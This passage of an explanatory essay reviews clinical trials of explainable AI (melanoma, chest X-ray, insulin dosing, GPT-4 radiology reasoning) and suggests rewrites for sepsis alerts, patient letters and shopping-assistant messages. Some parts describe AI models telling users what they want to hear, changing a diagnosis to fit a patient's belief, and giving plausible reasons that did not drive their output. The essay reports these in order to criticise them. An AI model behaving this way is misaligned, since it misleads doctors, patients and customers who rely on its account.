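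*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment that varied whether the advice was right. Clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review also warns of overreliance when explanations are very reassuring or time is short, as it often is in an emergency department. In the one real-time deployment that Ud Din and colleagues found, 45 emergency doctors received accurate predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses at all.

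### Named features on skin images

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that goes further than a heat map. It names features dermatologists already use, such as thick branching lines, and outlines where it found them. It diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features, so the named features are part of the calculation.

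The 116 clinicians in the study diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. Their average accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and explanation. The difference between the second and third phases was not significant (P = 0.34). Between those phases, the clinicians' confidence rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

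Agreement with the system also rose, from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though that change could be due to chance. The pattern resembles the invented example, but the numbers are smaller and much less certain. The explanation screen also showed clinicians which predictions were uncertain, but their trust barely differed, averaging 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

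In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when explanations were added (P = 0.013). The researchers suggest that the result was better than in 2024 because the newer model was more accurate, the participants had fewer other tasks, and the screen showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident.

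However, the order of the phases is a serious weakness. Every dermatologist saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then again with explanations, and a second look might have improved their accuracy anyway. The researchers reply that doctors remember few medical images, but the evidence they cite concerns radiology, and people can benefit from practice without remembering a particular image. A group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have shown whether the explanations made the difference. The gain is also small in absolute terms, at less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

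The newer system's explanations may also be less faithful. To improve its accuracy, the researchers trained it to predict the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so it can now list features that did not produce the diagnosis. The trial could not detect this because it measured only whether the dermatologists were right.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* avoids the problem of order by comparing separate groups of radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their average accuracy was 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explained AI, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Accuracy here is the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy X-rays correctly cleared. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, whose calculated rate fell from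 about 32% to 23%. This is stronger evidence for explanations than the melanoma result, but it comes from a single visual search task.

### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

Few trials include a scrambled explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) included one in its test of a system that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the recommended dose and an explanation, with at least a week between phases. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those chosen by a panel of specialists.

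| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation's extra effect on accuracy was not significant. The less experienced clinicians gained the most from the full system.

For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each influence was attached to the wrong patient fact. Specialists checked that the results made no medical sense. The benefit shrank or reversed, especially for the junior clinicians, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just their presence. But the test involved only ten cases and eight people, and the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the fall may only mean that the nonsense made the clinicians less sure.

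A nonsensical explanation also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The real explanations in this study came from a method related to SHAP, which the researchers had adjusted with medical rules. In one case, the unadjusted method found that the combination of a lower insulin dose and higher blood sugar had lowered the recommended dose. That is medically wrong, so the researchers added a rule that made the explanation show that the combination had raised the dose. They did not change the model that chose the doses. If the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the adjusted explanation would hide the fault from the clinician.

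A trial to test whether faithfulness matters therefore needs to compare faithful explanations with something more convincing than nonsense. It could give one group sensible medical reasons that somebody wrote from the patient's record without access to the model. If those reasons improved clinicians' accuracy as much as the faithful ones did, the benefit would come from having a medical argument, whether or not it described the model.

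### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit. In the study, 101 American radiologists each read 20 cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case, and typed a diagnosis for each. One group of 24 had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in.

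| Output shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

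The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying text was correct. In the group with step-by-step reasons, the text was wrong whenever the diagnosis was wrong.

The gain of 12.2 points is the effect of the diagnosis and the reasons together. A closer measure of what the reasons added is the difference between the last group and the radiologists who saw little more than a diagnosis, which is 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). But that difference also reflects how accurate the advice was, because GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out steps and in 15 when it didn't. If radiologists would have missed the extra diagnosis on their own and follow correct advice about nine times in ten, that one case accounts for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

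To address this, Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were right in all three formats, or wrong in all three. The step-by-step reasons then had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that the reasons were useless, because dropping cases makes a real effect harder to detect, and the researchers point out that the dropped cases were those where the AI's help made the most difference. In a regression on all the cases, which adjusted for whether the output was right, radiologists still did better with the reasons than with the plain diagnosis (P = 0.016). When the researchers adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage was no longer significant (P = 0.081). The study needs repeating because its result depends so much on the method of analysis.

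Their claim that step-by-step reasoning helped by letting physicians spot and correct the model's errors is harder to accept. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with the steps and 25.0% to 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The steps appear to reduce overreliance only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may have made radiologists stop looking for a sixth. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the steps contained an error (94.0%) than when they didn't (90.8%). If they had been using the steps to check the answer, one would expect the opposite. Neither comparison is conclusive, because that group had only four wrong diagnoses.

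The trial also shows why the assumption in the invented example matters. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The last group rejected GPT-4's advice in 70% of the cases where it was wrong. But given GPT-4's higher accuracy and how often the group followed its correct advice, these radiologists can have found the correct diagnosis in at most about 37% of those cases. When they rejected wrong advice, they must have chosen another wrong diagnosis roughly half the time or more.

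The trial shows that asking GPT-4 for steps made its output more useful to radiologists on these 20 cases. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading the reasons. A better-controlled trial would generate each answer once, with its steps, then show the steps to one group of radiologists and hide them from another. A third group could see the same diagnosis with steps that the researchers had altered.

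### When checking is cheaper than solving

One hypothesis for why the results vary so much is that an explanation improves decisions when checking it takes much less effort than solving the case. If a doctor needs ten minutes to work out a diagnosis and one minute to check the stated reasons, she will probably check them. If checking takes nine minutes, she might as well solve the case herself, and if she is in a hurry she will accept or ignore the advice without checking the reasons.

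The lung-lesion trial fits this pattern, because a small lesion on an X-ray is slow to find but quick to check for once something directs the radiologist to the right place. That would also explain why false alarms fell. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* gives similar evidence from six ophthalmologists who screened photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, explanations had only a small effect on overall accuracy, but the ophthalmologists decided faster with them. For mild disease, which is presumably the hardest to find and fairly easy to confirm, they improved significantly only when they had the explanations.

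A heat map would save much less work for the tumour grades. The surgeon can already see the tumour, and knowing which part of it influenced the model doesn't tell her the tumour's grade. A list of what influenced an insulin dose is also hard to check, because the clinician can confirm each blood sugar reading but not how many units it should add.

Other results fit less well. The biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues produced maps that highlighted the bones, which takes seconds to notice, but the maps still didn't undo the harm. In the 2025 melanoma study, dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points when they had explanations (16.7 on average, up from 14.2, when they agreed with the AI), so the explanations seem to have added work even as accuracy rose. Radiologists could compare GPT-4's steps with the images, but the steps didn't help them reject wrong diagnoses any better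 than a plain diagnosis did. Researchers can also easily decide, after seeing a result, that checking must have taken little effort. None of these trials varied that effort while keeping the advice the same.

An explanation that is easy to check can help only if the check would reveal the error. When the hospital's language-model adviser gives a diagnosis of coeliac disease, the doctor can quickly find out whether the low iron result and loose stools it cites are real. But the iron may be low because of heavy periods, and the loose stools may come from a new medicine. The diagnosis is then wrong even though every stated fact is correct, and the doctor may even become more confident in it because she has verified the reasons.

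The hospital could test this by giving all its doctors the same diagnoses and reasons, but giving only half the doctors links from each reason to the entry in the patient's record. The test would need to include some wrong diagnoses based on false facts and some based on true ones, and the hospital should time the decisions. If the hypothesis is right, the links will reduce overreliance when a stated fact is false but won't help when the facts are true and the conclusion is wrong. In the second case, the hospital should also check whether the links increase overreliance.

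## Deciding what to tell the doctor, the patient and the customer

If explanations add so little for doctors who already have an AI's advice, a hospital could reasonably leave out the reasons and report only how often the system is right, as some philosophers and doctors roughly recommend. Others reply that a patient can't learn from a good record why the system reached its conclusion about him, or whether his is one of the cases it gets wrong.

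### The case for tested accuracy

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, evidence that the drug worked was enough for doctors to prescribe it.

Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the control group. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it chooses a less accurate AI system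 because the system's explanations sound sensible.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an objection to post-hoc explanations. If one program explains another, someone still has to show that it describes the other correctly, and a clear heat map or decision tree doesn't prove this. This objection, like Rudin's, is weaker against direct reruns of the model. Durán and Jongsma would base trust on evidence that the algorithm is reliable, without requiring anyone to follow its calculations. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that common explanation methods may not serve their purpose for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation.

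The comparison with drugs assumes that somebody has tested the AI about as thoroughly. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the FDA had authorised most medical AI devices based on retrospective studies at a single site. It also cites a test of Epic's sepsis model at a large academic centre, in which the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis despite raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays. A model can also get worse when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or treats different patients, whereas aspirin stays the same drug. A hospital that wants to offer evidence of accuracy instead of reasons therefore needs recent figures from its own patients.

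### What an average leaves open

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, but about only 30 of the 50 who were on dialysis. The model was 90% accurate overall but 60% accurate for dialysis patients. The hospital could publish the 60% figure, although with so few patients the true figure might be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. For dialysis patients over 80 with diabetes, the hospital might have only three past cases, too few for a usable figure.

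A faithful reason, one that actually drove the score, can help when the figures don't cover a patient's case. Suppose a dialysis patient's score is high mainly because of his creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. His doctor knows that his creatinine is always high because his kidneys have failed, so if the note cites it, she can discount the score. If the note instead cites his temperature, which barely affected the score, she probably won't know to discount it, and she would have been better off with the 60% figure and no reasons.

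Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is not enough to justify acting on a result. Even with a reliable forecast that a man has a 12% risk of sepsis after bowel surgery, whether he should have the operation still depends on what he could gain from it and which risks he is willing to take.

Patients need several kinds of information to consent or object. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* summarises four that Ploug and Holm consider necessary for contesting a decision: how the system used the patient's data, its risk of bias, its measured performance, and how large a part it played in the decision. The hospital can supply most of this without explaining the model's calculations. But a patient who thinks a laboratory result is wrong also needs to know whether it affected the output. Finding that out requires a faithful explanation or rerunning the model.

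Reasons also matter for responsibility. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that clinicians are accountable both for following an AI's recommendation and for overriding it, though they rarely see the model's full logic. It seems unfair to blame a doctor for a fault she could not have noticed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation makes her position worse, because it makes the fault look like one she could have noticed.

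### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on explainable clinical AI in June 2025. According to its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, clinical AI tools should normally be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy. Exceptions to explainability should be rare, and even exempt tools need the data. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA adopts new AI policy* adds that explainability should not replace existing assessments such as randomised trials.

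Under the policy, a tool counts as explainable if a qualified person can interpret and act on its explanation of how it reached an output. The AMA wants regulators or specialty societies to judge this and does not accept a developer's own declaration. Such a body could rerun the tool with altered inputs and reject an explanation that didn't match the results. If it only asked doctors whether they understood the explanation, the false note about temperature and heart rate would pass.

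In June 2026 the AMA called for laws requiring health insurers to give doctors and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history of any AI tool used to refuse coverage (*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). It also wants audits at least once a year and after every material change. Anyone checking a refusal by rerunning the tool needs the version history to know which version produced it.

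### What doctors and patients ask for

Doctors say they want explanations, at least when explanations involve no trade-off. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. An earlier survey of 170 physicians also found that 88% preferred explainable AI, but *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that it didn't ask them to choose between explanations and accuracy. Citizens' juries that did weigh the two reached very different results, which suggests that patients may care less about explanations if accuracy would suffer.

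Health professionals don't necessarily want explanations as a reason to trust the system. In a survey of 41 health professionals (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, *Towards HCXAI*), clinical validation and bias ranked above explainability as trust factors, though respondents still asked for explanations to use in their work. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. A resident physician quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." These samples are small, but their findings are consistent.

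Patients and doctors may prefer different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. Both preferences carry a risk. Someone who hopes for a causal account of the illness may read one into a list of feature attributions, and "the program would have ranked this lower if your iron had been normal" can sound like advice to take iron tablets. The patient group's satisfaction with counterfactuals doesn't show that they understood them.

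Many patients are not told that AI was involved in their care. The Korea Times' *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026) cites figures showing that only 55% of professionals who use AI tell their patients, although four in five patients would like a clearer account of how it could help or harm them. Patients also want a doctor who can step in. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,330 American adults, in which 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% would want it to decide without a doctor's review. In a separate survey, 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Thompson calls this a gap of 20 percentage points, but the difference means little because the first figure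 is a share of patients and the second is a share of doctors who hold a belief about their patients.

An explanation can also make people less likely to object. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case decided with AI assistance. On a seven-point scale, their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with one of how it reached its recommendation. Fewer appeals save everyone trouble if the decisions are right, but people with good grounds for appeal might also give up. The cases were imaginary and not medical, so the effect on patients could be quite different in size. Still, the risk of discouraging valid objections is a good reason to include instructions for objecting in the explanation.

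### Warnings about error

People who work with a biased AI can pick up its bias and keep it after the AI is gone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings prevent this. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI that made a systematic error advised them on 60 images, and then they sorted 25 more without it.

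In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop people following wrong advice and copying the bias. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people copy the bias less.

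In the third experiment, people who had the AI made more errors than a group that worked without it, even though the warning gave them some protection. The task was unusually favourable to warnings, because people can sort such images well by themselves and lose little by ignoring the AI. If an AI is better than the doctor at a diagnosis, a strong warning could make her reject correct advice too. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work on a different task that found no difference between the two wordings. A hospital should therefore test its own warning, but writing "wrong for 20 of every 100 patients" instead of "80% accurate" takes no extra work.

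### A sepsis alert for a doctor

Suppose the doctor who ordered antibiotics at 11:40 sees the original alert below at noon. The figures in this and the next two examples are invented, but a hospital or shop could get its own by rerunning the system and following up past cases.

| | Original alert | Rewritten alert |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for sepsis | "Sepsis detected." | "Possible sepsis. Temperature 38.9°C, pulse 118, blood pressure 88/54. Lactate not measured." |
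| How the score arose | "Caused by low blood pressure, rapid pulse and fever." | "Score 46, alert threshold 40. Without the 11:40 antibiotic order, the score would be 31. With normal blood pressure, it would be 37." |
| What is unknown | Nothing stated | "The score does not show why blood pressure is low. A lactate result could raise or lower the score." |
| Errors in similar cases | "87% accurate." | "About 80 of every 100 patients with an alert do not have sepsis. When the alert follows an antibiotic order, about 65 do not. The model misses about 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis." |
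| How to object | Nothing stated | "Correct any wrong reading in the record and the score will update. Press Disagree to have the sepsis team review the alert." |

The word "detected" presents a score as a finding. "Caused by" could describe what produced the score or what produced the illness. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns that a doctor who sees low blood pressure listed as the top factor in a sepsis score will be tempted to work it into a causal explanation. The blood pressure could be low because the patient is bleeding, for instance.

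The 87% in the original is an AUROC of 0.87 mistaken for accuracy. An AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients. How often an alert is right also depends on how common sepsis is and where the hospital sets the threshold.

The two reruns show that the alert depended on both the antibiotic order and the low blood pressure. The doctor can see from this that the alert partly reflects her own suspicion. False alarms are less common after an antibiotic order, but this may only mean that doctors are good at choosing whom to treat. The altered patient in a rerun should be medically possible, a condition that *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* sets for counterfactuals. The blood pressure rerun meets this condition because someone can have a fever and a fast pulse with normal blood pressure.

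Five lines may be too many for a busy ward. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that, in a 2026 study of skin disease, clinicians did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. The hospital could show the readings, the antibiotic rerun and the false-alarm rate first, and put the rest behind a link.

### A language model's diagnosis for a patient

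The patient with tiredness, low iron and loose stools gets a letter about the hospital's AI adviser. His doctor had told the adviser that she was wondering about coeliac disease.

| | Original letter | Rewritten letter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the diagnosis | "You have coeliac disease." | "You may have coeliac disease. It can cause low iron, tiredness and loose stools, but so can other conditions. We would like to do a blood test to find out more." |
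| How the suggestion arose | "Our AI reasoned through your symptoms, and your doctor independently agrees." | "Your doctor suspected coeliac disease and told the AI program so. The program put it first in 18 of 20 tries. Without her remark, it did so in 9 of 20." |
| What is unknown | Nothing stated | "The program wrote reasons for its suggestion, but we cannot be sure that they are what led to it." |
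| Errors in similar cases | "The AI is 95% confident." | "We checked the program on 200 past patients with unexplained low iron. Its first suggestion was wrong for 60 of them." |
| How to object | Nothing stated | "Please tell us if any of these facts are wrong. You can ask another doctor to review your case without seeing the program's suggestion." |

The most misleading word in the original is "independently", because the doctor herself suggested the diagnosis to the program. Ankolekar (2026) describes a related problem, in which a clinician defers to an algorithm and then presents its conclusion as her own assessment. A review by another doctor who hasn't seen the program's answer avoids both problems.

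The program generated the 95% figure itself, and nobody has checked whether it is accurate. A published test score wouldn't be a good replacement. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 78% of complex cases from a medical journal. Those cases may have little in common with an ordinary patient's unexplained low iron, so the hospital should use results from its own patients, even if it has results for only 200 patients.

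MIT reports that people without medical training in the skin disease study trusted a language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The letter therefore gives details the patient can check against his own experience, such as "loose stools", rather than phrases he can do little with, such as "your overall pattern of symptoms".

He may also ask a chatbot about the letter at home. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that language models changed their diagnosis to fit a simulated patient's belief, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The simulated patients used more medical language than most real ones would, but the hospital could still sensibly advise him to describe his symptoms before mentioning coeliac disease. It could also suggest that he write down what is still uncertain and what he wants to ask, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively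 Misinformed Patient* recommends for patients who use AI before seeing a doctor.

### A product suggestion for a customer

The camper asks a marketplace's assistant for a stove. The assistant gets a list of five, and the seller of the one at the top has paid for that position.

| | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the product | "This is the perfect stove for you." | "This stove weighs 400 grams. Of 50 reviews that mention cold weather, 41 say it lit easily." |
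| How the suggestion arose | "I chose it because it lights well in the cold." | "The seller paid for this stove to be listed first. In our tests, the assistant picked it in 17 of 20 tries when it was first and in 6 of 20 when it was fifth." |
| What is unknown | Nothing stated | "We do not know how much the cold-weather reviews affected the choice." |
| Errors in similar cases | "94% match." | "Of every 100 customers who bought a stove the assistant suggested, 14 returned it. Of those who chose without it, 11 did." |
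| How to object | Nothing stated | "Press Compare Again to repeat the choice without paid positions. Press Report if a product fact is wrong." |

The rewritten message keeps the evidence about cold weather but no longer presents it as the reason for the choice. The marketplace could test whether that evidence was a reason by removing the cold-weather reviews and repeating the request.

A "94% match" has no clear meaning unless the marketplace defines what counts as a failure. Returns are a concrete measure, but they undercount disappointed customers because many people keep a mediocre stove to avoid the trouble of returning it. The difference between 14 and 11 may also reflect who uses the assistant. People who ask for help may know less about stoves and return more of them whatever they buy. To find out whether the assistant's advice is worse, the marketplace would need to assign customers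 at random to shop with or without it.

Few shoppers would read all of this for a cheap stove. On a phone screen, the marketplace could show "Paid position. Our assistant picks this stove more often when it is listed first", followed by the Compare Again button and a link to the rest.
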